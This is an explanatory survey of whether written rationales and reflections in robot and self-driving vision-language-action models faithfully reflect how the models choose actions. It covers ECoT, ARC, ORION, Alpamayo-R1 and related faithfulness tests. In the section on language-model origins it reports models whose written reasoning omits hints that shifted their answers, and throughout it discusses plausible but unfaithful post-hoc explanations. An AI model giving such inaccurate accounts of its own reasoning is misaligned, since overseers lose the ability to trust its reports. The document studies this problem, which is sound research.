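# Chain-of-thought rationales and self-reflection as explanations of robot and self-driving decisions

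## What it means for a robot or a self-driving car to explain itself

A vision-language-action (VLA) model is a neural network that takes in camera images and text and outputs movements for a robot or a vehicle. Many newer VLA models first generate a few words about the scene and the intended move, which their developers offer as an explanation of what the machine does. A reader who sees only the words and the movement can't tell whether the words are a good account of how the model arrived at the movement or a sensible remark that had no part in it.

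The name VLA goes back to RT-2, a robot model that Google announced in July 2023. As Lee (2026) explains in *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*, the model received a camera image and a prompt with a question, such as what the robot should do to move a Coke can to a photo of Taylor Swift. It returned a string like "1 128 91 241 5 101 127 217", which the robot used as a target position, angle and opening for its gripper. The arm moved a few inches, the camera supplied a new image, and the cycle repeated, perhaps dozens of times for one task. According to *Open X-Embodiment* (2023), a research paper that used RT-2, the model treats these numbers as ordinary text tokens, the small units in which language models read and write. Engineers could therefore take a vision-language model already trained on web images and text and fine-tune it to control a robot.

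In a car, the output is usually a trajectory, a sequence of the vehicle's positions over the next few seconds. Researchers call any function from observations to actions a policy, and here the policy is the whole network.

A model that outputs only a gripper position or a trajectory gives no reason for it. Older driving software had separate modules for perception, prediction and planning, so an engineer could at least check whether the perception module had detected the pedestrian. A VLA model has no such intermediate output to check, only billions of learned weights between the image and the action. The survey *An Anatomy of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) describes most of these models as black boxes for this reason, and adds that a robot that can't give its reasons is harder to debug and work beside. A well-known remedy is to have the model write out its reasoning.

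Suppose a car is approaching a crossing. Its model generates "slow down for the pedestrian" and then plans a trajectory on which the car brakes. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) start with nearly this example in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*. They identify two claims in the model's statement, that the stated reason contributed to the manoeuvre and that the pedestrian caused the slowing. Both can be false even if there is a pedestrian and the car brakes. For example, the car may already have been slowing, and the planner may have just kept slowing it.

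### Where an explanation can come from

The sentence about the pedestrian is a rationale, meaning text that a policy generates before or alongside an action and that purports to give the reasons for it. Researchers call a rationale with several steps a chain of thought. Alpamayo, NVIDIA's family of driving models, generates a one-sentence rationale before each trajectory. NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026) is about fitting models of this type onto a car's own computer.

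A reflection comes after the system has proposed a plan or failed at an attempt. A component of the system reviews the plan or attempt and uses the review to change what happens next. *VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes one driving model, CF-VLA, that proposes a manoeuvre, works through what would happen, and corrects the manoeuvre if the outcome looks unsafe. At the crossing, the model might first plan to keep its speed, then predict that the pedestrian will be in the lane by the time it arrives, and revise the plan to brake. As with a rationale, we can doubt whether the reflection caused the decision, because a plan can change after a criticism for some other reason.

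The remaining source is the network's internal activity. Researchers look there for features, meaning directions or units that correspond to something recognisable, such as a pedestrian or a speed. They might find a feature that is active whenever a pedestrian is in view, suppress it, and see whether the car still brakes. This is mechanistic interpretability, which *Mechanistic interpretability for steering vision-language-action models* (2025) defines by its aim of finding the causal mechanisms that determine a model's output. Tools such as sparse autoencoders, which re-express the activity as a few features at a time, help researchers find these features. That paper cited relatively little work of this kind on robots, but a year later *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) cited several attempts to steer VLA models from the inside, and a study that covered five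 of them. Features have the advantage that they are part of the computation, but they don't come with descriptions, so a person has to decide what each one stands for and may get that wrong.

### How an action can bypass its rationale

Write o for the observation (camera images, recent speed and positions, any instruction), z for the rationale and a for the action. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, express the probability that a policy π produces a given text and a given action as a product:

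π(a, z | o) = π(a | z, o) π(z | o)

The right-hand factor, π(z | o), is the probability of the rationale given the scene. The other factor is the probability of the action given both the rationale and the scene. The formula is the chain rule of probability, which holds for any pair of quantities, so it alone doesn't limit how the policy works.

The model plans its trajectory a from both the rationale z and the camera images o. Training can therefore produce a network that ignores the rationale, so that π(a | z, o) equals π(a | o) for every text z. Such a car would brake for the pedestrian the same way if someone replaced its rationale with "the road is clear".

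A self-driving model's explanations can match its driving most of the time even if neither influences the other, because both depend on the same scene. Suppose that, with a pedestrian at the crossing, the model generates "slow down" in 95% of cases and independently plans to brake in 95% of cases. The text and the planned trajectory then match in 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 90.5% of cases.

Removing the direct path from scene to action would give the policy the form π(a | z) π(z | o), so the scene could affect the action only through the words. Foutter and colleagues describe an even stricter chain, in which the rationale has several stages and each stage depends only on the one before it. But "slow down for the pedestrian" doesn't give the distance to the crossing or the curve of the lane, and a planner given only those words could hardly position the car. All four driving models that Manalu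 and colleagues tested plan from the text and the scene together. It is reasonable to hope that the words determine the decision and the direct path supplies the detail, but the architecture doesn't guarantee this.

In *More Than Meets the Eye?*, Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) found driving models whose plans barely depended on their written reasoning. They fine-tuned vision-language models on about 50,000 driving samples with written reasoning, and withheld different parts of the input from different models. On recorded drives, over a three-second horizon, the model with reasoning scored 92.56 (higher is better), a model that generated no reasoning scored 92.58, and one with neither reasoning nor camera images scored 92.92. With images and reasoning but without the car's speed, past positions and navigation goal, the score fell to 54.56. When the researchers replaced the decision in the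 first model's reasoning with an incompatible one from another scene, it still scored 92.39. The plans evidently came from the car's own recent motion. This shortcut is easy to learn because three seconds of driving mostly continues the motion of the seconds before, and these models received the motion data as text, which made it easier still.

Other policies do act on their written reasoning. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026) reports a test on DeepThinkVLA, a robot policy that reasons in plain text, using simulated tasks in which only the instruction determines the goal. When the experimenters changed the object named in the instruction, the success rate fell. They then kept the corrupted instruction but gave the policy the rationale it generates when the instruction is correct. That change alone raised the success rate by 47.8 percentage points. All these designs allow a policy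 to bypass its rationale, so whether a particular policy does so has to be tested.

### What a good explanation could mean

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguished two qualities of explanations that earlier work had often conflated. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to a human reader, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process that produced the output. They considered a plausible but unfaithful explanation the worst case, and imagined a judge relying on a convincing but false account of why a model expects a defendant to reoffend.

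Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that human raters cannot measure faithfulness. If people understood the model well enough to judge whether an explanation was true to it, they would not need the explanation, so their ratings can only measure plausibility. Testing whether people perform better with explanations than without them does not measure faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a hypothetical system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers with highlighted words and would make better decisions, but they would learn nothing true about how the system works.

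In their view, faithfulness is a matter of degree, because any explanation short enough to read leaves something out. Researchers have not yet agreed on how to measure it. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls this an open validation problem because the available tests are proxies that rest on different assumptions, and their results can vary by task or model.

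A rationale is grounded if its statements are true of the scene the model observed. "Slow down for the pedestrian" is not grounded if there is no pedestrian. Nguyen and colleagues tested grounding in CARLA, a driving simulator. They had three language models label each rationale and took the majority verdict. In 60–72% of pedestrian scenarios, ORION, a driving model that answers questions about the scene before it plans, mentioned things that were not there. The rate for two Alpamayo models was 3–21%, even though ORION was trained in CARLA and they were not.

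Reasoning-action consistency means that the action carries out the rationale. If the text calls for slowing down, for example, the planned trajectory slows down. Faithfulness requires this consistency, but the 90.5% example shows that consistency is not enough, and ORION shows the gap between the two in a real system. Its stated intention to speed up, hold speed or slow down was compatible with its planned motion in 74–100% of cases, depending on the scenario and the distance. Nguyen and colleagues then took a rationale that ORION had generated while braking and inserted it at every step of a drive along an empty road. It shortened the planned three-second distance at 81.9% of steps, by 0.437 metres on average. Shuffling the words into nonsense had nearly the same effect, at 81.4% of steps and 0.429 metres. A string that repeated the single word "depicts" had almost twice the effect. The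 text therefore affects ORION's planner, but its meaning does not seem to drive the change. Alpamayo 1.5 showed the reverse pattern. Its driving matched its text less often, partly because the text still called for braking after the car had almost stopped, but changing the meaning of the text changed the driving in the expected direction.

Foutter and colleagues distinguish functional reasoning, which improves performance, from faithful reasoning. *Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning* (Chen, Belkhale and colleagues, 2025) shows why the distinction matters. The study trained robot policies on rationales that named subtasks, object positions and movements, but left the rationales out of some training examples so that the policy could also act without them. On LIBERO-90, a simulated benchmark of manipulation tasks, this policy succeeded about 90% of the time without generating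 any text at run time. It matched the policy that wrote full reasoning and clearly beat one that had never seen a rationale. The rationales had improved the network's internal representations during training, but they don't explain any of the individual movements the robot later made. On a real robot, the policy that wrote full reasoning did best, so generating text at run time can also help. Either way, a higher success rate is poor evidence that a rationale describes how the policy chose its action.

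### The language-model origins of the problem

Written reasoning can omit what influenced a decision, a problem researchers first observed in language models that answer questions. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues gave models prompts that hinted at a particular answer. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) reports that the hints shifted the models' answers considerably, but the written reasoning never mentioned them. Nguyen and colleagues put the largest shift at 36%.

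*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tests whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning by editing that reasoning. The edits cut it short, inserted a mistake and let the model continue, reworded it, or replaced it with rows of dots. Lanham and colleagues note that text generated before an answer does not necessarily cause it. If the answer stays the same when the reasoning is removed, the model probably did not use it to reach the answer. Results varied widely across eight multiple-choice tasks. The reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of mostly school-level science questions. Rows of dots did not improve accuracy, so the benefit of reasoning did not come just from extra computing time. Larger models' reasoning was less faithful on most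 of the tasks.

Such tests usually record whether an answer changes. A trajectory isn't picked from a set of options, so Manalu and colleagues adapted the method to measure how far the planned path moves, in metres.

The hint experiments can fairly be criticized for using artificial hints. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cites work without hints in which models sometimes answered "Yes" both when asked whether X is greater than Y and when asked whether Y is greater than X, and gave reasoning to support each answer. The effects of hints are still easier to count, and Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, used hints to compare two more recent reasoning models. They kept only the questions on which adding a hint changed the answer. Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint's influence in 89.4% of those cases, and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B in 54.3%.

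## How robot policies are trained to write a rationale before acting

A large chatbot will usually reason in steps if a user asks it to. The open language models inside the robot policies of 2024 were too small to do this well, and the recordings used to train these policies contained images, instructions and movements but no reasons. Developers who wanted a policy to generate rationales therefore first needed rationales for it to imitate. Zawalski, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Robotic Control via Embodied Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, had other AI models write them. Researchers still compare newer methods with the resulting policy, ECoT.

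### What the policy generates before it moves

Zawalski and colleagues built ECoT on OpenVLA, a policy with 7 billion parameters that encodes each movement as seven tokens. ECoT generates text before those seven tokens. It restates the task, lists the steps of a plan, and picks the current step and a simple movement such as "move left", with a reason for each. Then it gives the pixel coordinates of the gripper and of a box around each visible object in the camera image. The fields appear in the same order for every task, and each new token can depend on the image and on everything generated so far.

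The table shows one complete rationale, or trace, that the policy generated after the robot picked up a mushroom, with two fields slightly shortened. The last column gives the source of the training examples for each field.

| Field | Generated text | Source of the training labels |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Put the mushroom in the white cup | Language model |
| Plan | Go to the mushroom, pick it up, move to the cup, drop it in | Language model |
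| Reason for the sub-task | The mushroom is picked up, so the cup is next | Language model |
| Sub-task | Move to the cup | Language model |
| Reason for the movement | The cup is positioned below the arm | Language model |
| Movement | Move down | The arm's recorded motion |
| Gripper position | (111, 61) | Image models and the arm's recorded position |
| Objects | White cup (124, 25, 176, 113); wooden table (13, 21, 241, 248); wooden table (10, 21, 249, 250) | Object detector |
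| Action | Seven tokens, each with 256 possible values | The human operator's recorded command |

This trace has mistakes. The policy listed the table twice, and a person watching the robot objected that the cup was in front of the gripper.

### Labels written after the demonstration

The recordings came from Bridge V2, a collection of about 60,000 demonstrations in which people controlled a robot arm remotely. Zawalski and colleagues ran them through a series of existing models, which took seven days. A vision-language model described the scene, and an object detector used the description to draw boxes around the objects. A short program compared the arm's position with its position four time steps later and turned the difference into a phrase like "move down" or "close gripper". Two more image models helped locate the gripper. Finally, the language model Gemini 1.0 received the instruction,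 the scene description and the list of movements, all as text, and wrote the plan, the sub-tasks and the reasons.

The prompt attributed the movements to an "optimal policy" that had completed the task, and Gemini had to write the reasoning that justified each one. Its labels therefore give reasons a sensible agent might have had for movements that had already happened. The human operators had left no record of their own reasons, and the ECoT policy didn't exist yet, so the labels can't describe how either of them chose a movement. When the trained policy generates "The cup is positioned below the arm", it is predicting what Gemini would have written at that point in a demonstration.

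The text may still affect the action, because the policy generates the action afterwards. But training only rewards the policy for matching Gemini's text and the operator's movement, and doesn't check whether the policy's own text led to its movement.

Some fields in the rationale are better grounded than others. The movement label summarises what the arm did next, so a correct movement field contains much of the action. Anyone can check the bounding boxes and gripper position against the image. The stated reasons have no such check, although readers would most naturally take them for the explanation.

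### Results on a real arm, and corrections by people

Zawalski and colleagues tested each policy in 314 trials on a WidowX robot arm with a single camera. Some tasks were familiar from training, such as putting a mushroom in a pot. Others depended on spatial relations, on objects the policy had never handled, or on new kinds of instruction, such as putting "the edible object" in a bowl. They ran the tasks with the camera at its usual angle and again at an unfamiliar one.

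OpenVLA, trained on the same demonstrations without rationales, succeeded in 44% of trials from the usual angle and 30% from the new one. ECoT succeeded in 66% and 64%, an average gain of 28 percentage points, which Zawalski and colleagues give as their main result. They also trained a version whose text covered only the sub-tasks, as an ordinary chain of thought would. It succeeded in 48% of trials from each angle, so including the fields about movements and positions raised the success rate by another 16 to 18 points. RT-2-X, a robot model with 55 billion parameters that was trained on more robot data, succeeded in 47% and 48%.

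The standard errors are about 4 points, so the overall gain is solid, but it did not hold for every task. From the usual angle, ECoT put a mushroom in a tall cup in 30% of attempts, compared with 80% for OpenVLA, though there were few trials.

The traces also helped the researchers diagnose failures. In one trial, the robot was supposed to pick up a screwdriver but reached for a hammer, which it had labelled as a screwdriver in its text. Zawalski and colleagues warn that a policy could generate one plan and carry out another, but they found that text and action often correlated strongly, which is evidence of reasoning-action consistency but not of faithfulness. Chen and colleagues later published traces from similar policies in which some details were wrong or invented, but the robot still completed the task.

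An experiment with human corrections gives better evidence because it changed the reasoning trace. Zawalski and colleagues chose three of the hardest tasks, on which ECoT had succeeded 32% of the time. A person could interrupt each attempt once with a remark such as "release the mushroom now!" ChatGPT rewrote the trace to fit the remark, and the policy acted on the new trace for five steps. The success rate rose by 48 percentage points, to about 80%. OpenVLA and RT-2-X improved less when they also got one correction per attempt, which ChatGPT worked into their instructions.

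The text can therefore change what the robot does. But the person also supplied information that the policy had lacked, and a corrected trace normally names the movement to make, which is the part of the trace most closely tied to the action. A robot could follow "move forward" when a person inserts it and still ignore its own sentence about the cup the rest of the time.

### The delay before each action

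An ECoT trace takes about 350 tokens, while an OpenVLA action takes seven. Chen and colleagues measured the resulting slowdown. On a consumer graphics card, an ECoT policy produced 0.3 to 0.5 actions per second, while a policy of the same design without text produced 3 to 4. The robot waits two to three seconds before each movement instead of about a third of a second. On a data-centre chip with optimised software, ECoT still produced only 1 to 1.2 actions per second.

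Zawalski and colleagues reduced the delay by keeping the high-level text fixed for five steps at a time. This made the policy 24% faster, and its success rate didn't fall in a small test of 25 trials (72%, against 63% with fresh text at every step). They used this setting for their main results. They also tried updating the text in the background with a second copy of the policy, which was 40% faster than the original but needed twice the computing power. Fast ECoT, a later attempt to speed up these policies, included its own measure of faithfulness.

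Both shortcuts make the explanation less current. If the plan is four movements old, a reader who wants to know why the arm just moved is reading text the policy generated for an earlier scene.

### Why training on rationales helps

Because generating a rationale delays the robot, it would help to know whether the robot needs the text at all. Chen and colleagues considered three explanations for why rationales improve success. Learning to generate them might improve the network's internal representations, for example by making them encode the location of the relevant object. Rationales might act as a curriculum, so that the policy first learns the easy step from "move left" to the matching action and only later the hard step from image to action. Or the extra tokens might simply give the network more computation.

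The study used a separate training method to isolate each explanation. For the first, it trained a policy on rationales and then on actions, or on both at once in separate examples. It also tried the method already described, which leaves rationales out of some training examples. For the curriculum explanation, the policy received rationales as input but was never trained to generate them. For the extra-computation explanation, 100 to 300 meaningless full stops replaced the rationale.

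The simulated results below are averages over the standard LIBERO-90 tasks and two harder versions, one with the objects moved and one with unrelated objects added as well. Each policy made 13,500 simulated attempts. The tests on a real arm covered four policies and 444 trials in all.

| Training method | Text at run time | Simulation | Real arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full ECoT | Rationale | 76.6% | 77.5% |
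| Rationales missing from some examples | None | 76.4% | 60.4% |
| Rationales first, then actions | None | 72.8% | 69.4% |
| Rationales as input only | None | 70.3% | not tested |
| Rationales and actions in separate examples | None | 69.3% | not tested |
| No rationales | None | 67.4% | 50.5% |
| Full stops instead of rationales | Full stops | 63.4–63.9% | not tested |

These results favour the first explanation. Every method that taught the policy to generate rationales beat the policy that had never seen one, even with the text switched off. The results support the curriculum explanation only weakly, by about 3 points. The full stops made performance worse, and rows of dots had also failed to help the language models that Lanham and colleagues tested. Chen and colleagues used a small policy of 1 billion parameters for the simulations, so the full-stop result might not hold for every model.

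Writing a rationale before acting clearly helped on the real arm. The 60.4% in the table comes from the policy that Zawalski and colleagues released in 2024, run with its rationales switched off. It could already act without them because many of its training examples happened to lack them. Switching them off lowered its score by 17 points. It still scored 10 points higher than the policy trained without rationales, but that smaller difference is uncertain because each figure has a standard error of more than 4 points. With the rationales off, the robot more often picked up the wrong object or bumped into obstacles. Chen and colleagues suspect that LIBERO-90 is narrow enough for a policy to memorise the right reasoning for each task, while the real tasks varied too much for that.

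The text-free policies run about three times as fast as ECoT, but they produce no rationale to read. What they learned from the rationales is stored in the network's weights. After an accident, a developer could switch the text back on and run the policy on the same images, but that would be a different computation from the one that moved the arm. Similarly, if a robot explains itself to visitors in a demonstration but works with the text off the rest of the time, the explanations come from a different computation from the one that controls its normal work.

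### Traces that explain the next action

Since 2024, developers have also tried intermediate steps other than sentences, such as predicted depth or a sketch of the gripper's path, and some policies now reason without any text. In October 2026, Puthumanaillam, Sun and colleagues (2026) returned to sentences in *ARC*. They suspected that the older formats added too little to what the policy could get from the image. To check, they trained π0.5, a VLA model from the company Physical Intelligence, on ECoT-style text and, separately, on sub-tasks alone. They then looked at attention, a measure of how strongly one part of the network draws on another. In both cases, the part that produces movements drew mostly on the images and very little on the text.

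Their remedy was to make each trace explain the next few movements by the effect they should have. An ARC trace has seven fields: the state of the scene, why it matters, what could follow from it, the effect to aim for, the action, what to avoid, and whether the task is complete. In one example, the robot is holding a marker in front of a pot. According to the trace, the next small motion will decide whether the marker goes in or misses, the robot should line it up and let go only once it is over the opening, and an off-centre release could hit the rim.

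As with ECoT, AI models wrote the labels after the demonstrations were recorded. Gemini 2.5 Pro described demonstrations from the DROID dataset and picked out important frames, and GPT-5.5 wrote a trace for each frame. This produced about 1.2 million labelled frames from 75,000 demonstrations. The prompts were more careful than in 2024. They called for awkward and failed motions as well as clean ones and included an instruction to GPT-5.5 not to draw on later frames, but each trace is still another model's account of why a movement made sense.

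Good labels weren't enough to make π0.5 use the text. After training on accurate traces alone, its predicted movements changed little when the trace contradicted the demonstration. Puthumanaillam and colleagues therefore replaced about 5% of the traces with contradictory ones and added a penalty:

penalty = max(0, m − d)²

Here d is the average difference between the movement the policy predicts from the contradictory text and the movement in the demonstration, and m is a fixed margin. If the policy ignores the text and predicts the demonstrated movement, d is near zero and the penalty is large. Once d exceeds m, the penalty disappears. This trains the policy to depart from the demonstrated movement when given contradictory text, but doesn't specify which movement to make instead. Since all the contradictory traces begin with "Do not grasp the", a network could in principle learn to react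 to that phrase and ignore the rest.

The second model, NVIDIA's Cosmos3-Nano-Policy, predicts future camera images along with its movements. Its language component is four times as large as π0.5's, and its movements already changed in response to contradictory text, so it didn't need the penalty.

Both models improved without new demonstrations. On RoboLab-120, a set of 120 simulated tasks, π0.5 went from 28.0% to 45.3% with ordinary instructions and Cosmos3-Nano-Policy from 36.8% to 48.8%. With vague instructions, π0.5 went from 15.2% to 45.1% and Cosmos3-Nano-Policy from 20.6% to 44.9%. On 50 new simulated tasks that require reasoning, such as putting every item in a bowl except one, they gained 46.8 and 50.0 points, respectively. Puthumanaillam and colleagues also tested π0.5 on a real arm, with three attempts at each of 28 tasks. Its success rate there rose from 9.5% to 91.7%, according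 to the project page for *ARC*.

However, neither policy writes its own traces in these tests. A separate vision-language model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B by default, writes a paragraph based on the current camera images, and the policy receives it as input. Puthumanaillam and colleagues chose this arrangement because the policies were better at using traces than at generating them. This means a much larger model interprets the scene and the instruction for the robot, which is help the original policies didn't have. The gains were largest for vague instructions, where such help is most useful, but were still 11 to 17 points for specific ones.

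The text in ARC is therefore closer to ongoing instructions for the policy than to a robot's explanation of its own behavior. The outside model is told in its prompt that no person will read the paragraph. If the policy follows the instructions closely, they are a fair guide to what it is trying to do. But the outside model has no access to the policy's internal activity, so it can't report how the policy turned the instructions into a movement.

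Puthumanaillam and colleagues did not test faithfulness directly. They show that a policy trained on ARC traces pays much more attention to the text, but note that attention alone doesn't establish that behaviour depends on the text. Their remarks about contradictory traces are closer to a test of faithfulness, but they don't report how much editing a trace changes the action. Chen and colleagues' results show why success rates can't measure this either. Puthumanaillam and colleagues also warn that a policy more responsive to the text will act on the text's mistakes. Their system checks each paragraph for length, format and a few required phrases before passing it on, but doesn't check whether it describes the scene accurately.

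ARC deals with the delay by letting the robot keep moving while the outside model writes. The arm carries out 15 actions per second in batches of 15, and in one real-robot trial a new paragraph arrived about once a second. This arrangement adds only about 10 milliseconds to each control cycle but requires a second model running on its own hardware. If a paragraph is late or fails the format check, the policy continues with the previous one, even if the scene has changed. Before the first paragraph arrives, the policy uses a fixed, prewritten text about an open gripper waiting above a table.

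## How driving models explain their manoeuvres

*Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles* (Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues, 2018) describes an early system that used one network to drive and another to explain the driving in writing. The controller set the car's speed and direction from video, and a captioning network described each manoeuvre and gave a reason, such as that the car was slowing because the light was red. The captioner learned from BDD-X, a dataset for which people watched nearly 7,000 driving videos and wrote down what each driver did and why. Kim and colleagues also trained it to attend to the same parts of the image as the controller, so that its reasons would concern things the controller had used. The captioner's output did not feed back into the controller, so the explanations had no effect on how the car drove.

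The British company Wayve built a similar commentator, LINGO-1, in 2023. Some of its training data came from expert drivers who explained their decisions aloud as they drove, so those reasons came from the person choosing the manoeuvres, unlike the labels that Gemini wrote for ECoT. But LINGO-1 did not control a car. In LINGO-2, from 2024, a single language model generated both the commentary and the trajectory, and it could follow instructions such as "pull over".

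A model that only comments on the driving is like a passenger guessing why the driver braked. The guess may be good, but it had no effect on the braking. Text might influence a trajectory if the planner can read it before producing that trajectory. A model that generates one token at a time can use only earlier tokens, so a rationale written after the trajectory can't influence it. In *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought*, a survey of 130 driving methods, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn of post-hoc rationalisation, in which text looks like reasoning although a separate planner produced the action. Most of the models below generate the text first, but they pass it to the planner in different ways.

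### From the text to the trajectory

In *ORION* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the text and the scene reach the planner through a single vector. One module compresses the current camera images and a memory of earlier ones into tokens for a language model. In answer to questions, the language model describes the scene, reviews what happened earlier and reasons about the right action. It then answers a final planning question with a special token, s. Because s comes last, it can draw on the scene, the history, the questions and the model's own answers. The planner receives only the vector for s and turns it into six candidate trajectories, one for each possible navigation command.

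This stops the planner from bypassing the language model and using the camera images directly. The language model can still bypass its own answers, because s can draw directly on the scene tokens. During training, the planner converts both s and the recorded trajectory into probability distributions, and a penalty on the difference between them teaches the network to encode the trajectory in s, regardless of where the information comes from. The planner also can't isolate a word such as "pedestrian", because s mixes whatever the answers contribute with everything else. This may be why nonsense text could slow ORION almost as much as a real rationale in the experiment by Nguyen and colleagues.

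ORION still drives fairly well. It completed 54.62% of routes on Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short routes in the CARLA simulator. Fu and colleagues report that this is 19.61 percentage points above the best earlier system. The planner and the visual memory were also new, so we can't tell from the score how much the answers helped.

*AutoVLA* (Zhou, Cai and colleagues, 2025) has no separate planner. It adds about 2,000 action tokens, each representing half a second of movement, to the vocabulary of a vision-language model. The model writes its reasoning and then continues with action tokens in the same sequence. Each action token can draw on the whole rationale, so the text can influence the movement more directly than in ORION. But each token can also draw on the images and earlier action tokens, so the movement need not depend on the text. AutoVLA also has a fast mode for simple scenes that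 generates action tokens without any reasoning.

Alpamayo-R1, which NVIDIA presented in 2025, writes text one token at a time but uses a separate network, the action expert, to generate the trajectory. As the vision-language model processes the images, the car's recent motion and the rationale, each of its layers stores two vectors per token, called a key and a value. The action expert looks up these vectors while it generates the trajectory, which consists of 64 pairs of numbers, an acceleration and a curvature for every tenth of a second.

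The action expert uses flow matching, a relative of the diffusion methods behind image generators. In training, it sees a human driver's trajectory a mixed with random noise ε:

aₜ = t·a + (1 − t)·ε

The mixture is pure noise at t = 0 and the human trajectory at t = 1. The expert predicts the direction from noise to trajectory, v(aₜ, o, z), where o is the observation and z the rationale, and its training error is

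‖v(aₜ, o, z) − (a − ε)‖²

When the car drives, the expert starts from noise and produces a trajectory by taking small steps (ten by default) along the predicted direction. The rationale can influence each step, but the expert can still bypass it if o alone predicts the human trajectory equally well.

The images come before the rationale in the sequence, so the rationale doesn't change their stored vectors. It can therefore affect the trajectory only through its own keys and values. These can contain more information than the words do, because the network computes them from the images as well as the text. For example, the vectors for "slow down for the pedestrian" might encode the pedestrian's distance, which the sentence doesn't state.

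NVIDIA also prevents the expert's training error from changing the vision-language model. The expert has to use the model's representations as they are, and its errors can't train the model to encode trajectories in words in a way readers wouldn't understand. In ORION, by contrast, the planner's training signal does update the language model.

### The Chain of Causation labels

NVIDIA's researchers blamed earlier datasets for some of the weakness of written reasoning in driving. They found three kinds of fault:

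- Some labels were too vague to imply a manoeuvre, such as advice to be cautious near a person pushing a trolley.
- Others listed facts with no bearing on the decision, such as sunny weather.
- Some gave causes that the driver couldn't have known about yet, because the labeller had watched the whole video, including what happened after the decision.

The Chain of Causation format ties each rationale to a fixed list of driving decisions. A label contains at most one decision about speed and one about steering.

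| Speed | Steering |
|---|---|
| Keep to a target speed | Keep to the lane |
| Follow the vehicle ahead | Merge or split between roads |
| Adapt to a curve, bump or other road feature | Move over within the lane |
| Search for a gap | Cross the lane line briefly to pass an obstacle |
| Accelerate to overtake | Change lane |
| Yield to another road user | Pull over |
| Stop at a light, sign or line | Turn |
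| | Abort a manoeuvre |

The causes come from an open list that includes other road users, traffic lights, signs, lane markings, the route and the weather. A label should mention only the causes that affect the decision.

To keep later events out of the reasons, NVIDIA chose a keyframe for each label, usually half a second before the car began to change its behaviour. Human labellers first watched only the two seconds before the keyframe and marked the possible causes. They then watched the next six seconds, identified the driver's decision and wrote a rationale from the causes they had already marked. A second person checked each label, and auditors also reviewed 10 to 20% of them.

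People wrote about a tenth of the labels. For the rest, a program found keyframes by detecting changes in the car's motion, and models such as GPT-5 wrote the rationales from the video, the trajectory and a list of movements. The dataset has 700,000 labelled video segments, according to NVIDIA's *Alpamayo 1* (2025), the model card for the public weights. NVIDIA's *LLM Info*, an overview of the model family from August 2026, gives 3 million for the same model.

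NVIDIA then used GPT-5 to grade labels with true-or-false questions about the decision, the causes and the link between them. The structured labels scored 132.8% higher on causal relationships than free-form ones. These scores call for caution because GPT-5 had also helped to write the labels, although its grades agreed with human grades in 92% of cases.

The rules produce better-grounded labels than free description would, but each label is still someone else's explanation for a human driver's manoeuvre, as the ECoT labels were for a robot operator's. The labels also depend on convention. Under one rule, if a car stops behind another car at a red light, the labeller should give the stopped car as the cause and leave out the light, even though the driver may well have braked for the light. A model trained on these labels will mention the car ahead in such a scene because labellers do, whatever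 its own network responded to.

### What the reasoning added to the driving

NVIDIA trained Alpamayo-R1 in three stages. In the first, the vision-language model learned to express trajectories as 128 discrete tokens, two for each of the 64 steps, and the action expert learned to generate the same trajectories by flow matching. In the second, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the Chain of Causation data taught the model to reproduce the labelled rationale and the human trajectory. As with ECoT, this training doesn't reward the model for basing the trajectory on the rationale. NVIDIA acknowledged that after this stage a model might still cite things not in the scene or plan a trajectory that contradicted its rationale.

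The fine-tuned model drove better than one trained on trajectories alone. In an open-loop test on difficult recorded scenes, each model proposed six trajectories, and NVIDIA measured how far the closest was from the human driver's trajectory over six seconds. The average distance was 0.994 metres for the trajectory-only model and 0.868 metres for the fine-tuned one, which NVIDIA reports as a 12% improvement. A third model, which wrote only short movement descriptions such as "gentle decelerate", reached 0.928 metres, so about half of the gain did not require the text to state causes. On ordinary scenes with route information, the distance fell by only 4.8%, from 0.834 to 0.794 metres.

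The closed-loop test used 75 difficult scenarios in AlpaSim, NVIDIA's simulator. The car left the road in 11% of them, compared with 17% for the trajectory-only model, and came too close to another road user in 3%, compared with 4%. Each figure is uncertain by 2 or 3 percentage points, so the difference in close encounters means little. NVIDIA advertises a 35% reduction in close encounters, but the detailed results show that reduction in the off-road rate instead. The distance driven between incidents rose from 0.38 to 0.50 km, but it hardly changed, from 0.86 to 0.87 km, when only the close encounters that were the car's fault were counted.

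These comparisons can't separate the effect of the text from the effect of the training that produced it. Chen and colleagues found that robot policies could keep much of the benefit of rationales without generating the text, and the same might be true of driving models. Tang and colleagues, who also work at NVIDIA, suggest that written reasoning may be most useful as a training aid.

### Rewards for good reasons and matching actions

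The third stage was reinforcement learning (RL). For each scene, the model generates several pairs of rationale and trajectory. Each pair i receives a reward rᵢ, and training makes a pair more likely if its reward is above the group's average:

Aᵢ = rᵢ − r̄

The reward scores the quality of the reasoning, its consistency with the trajectory, and the trajectory itself. An extra penalty keeps the model from drifting too far from its fine-tuned version.

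A large reasoning model grades the rationale from 0 to 5. It receives the last camera images and the Chain of Causation label, and checks whether the rationale describes the same behaviour as the label and gives valid causes. Using this grade as a reward in reinforcement learning (RL) can improve grounding. In one of NVIDIA's examples, the fine-tuned model described ordinary traffic at a construction site, but after RL it mentioned the barriers and the need to move right.

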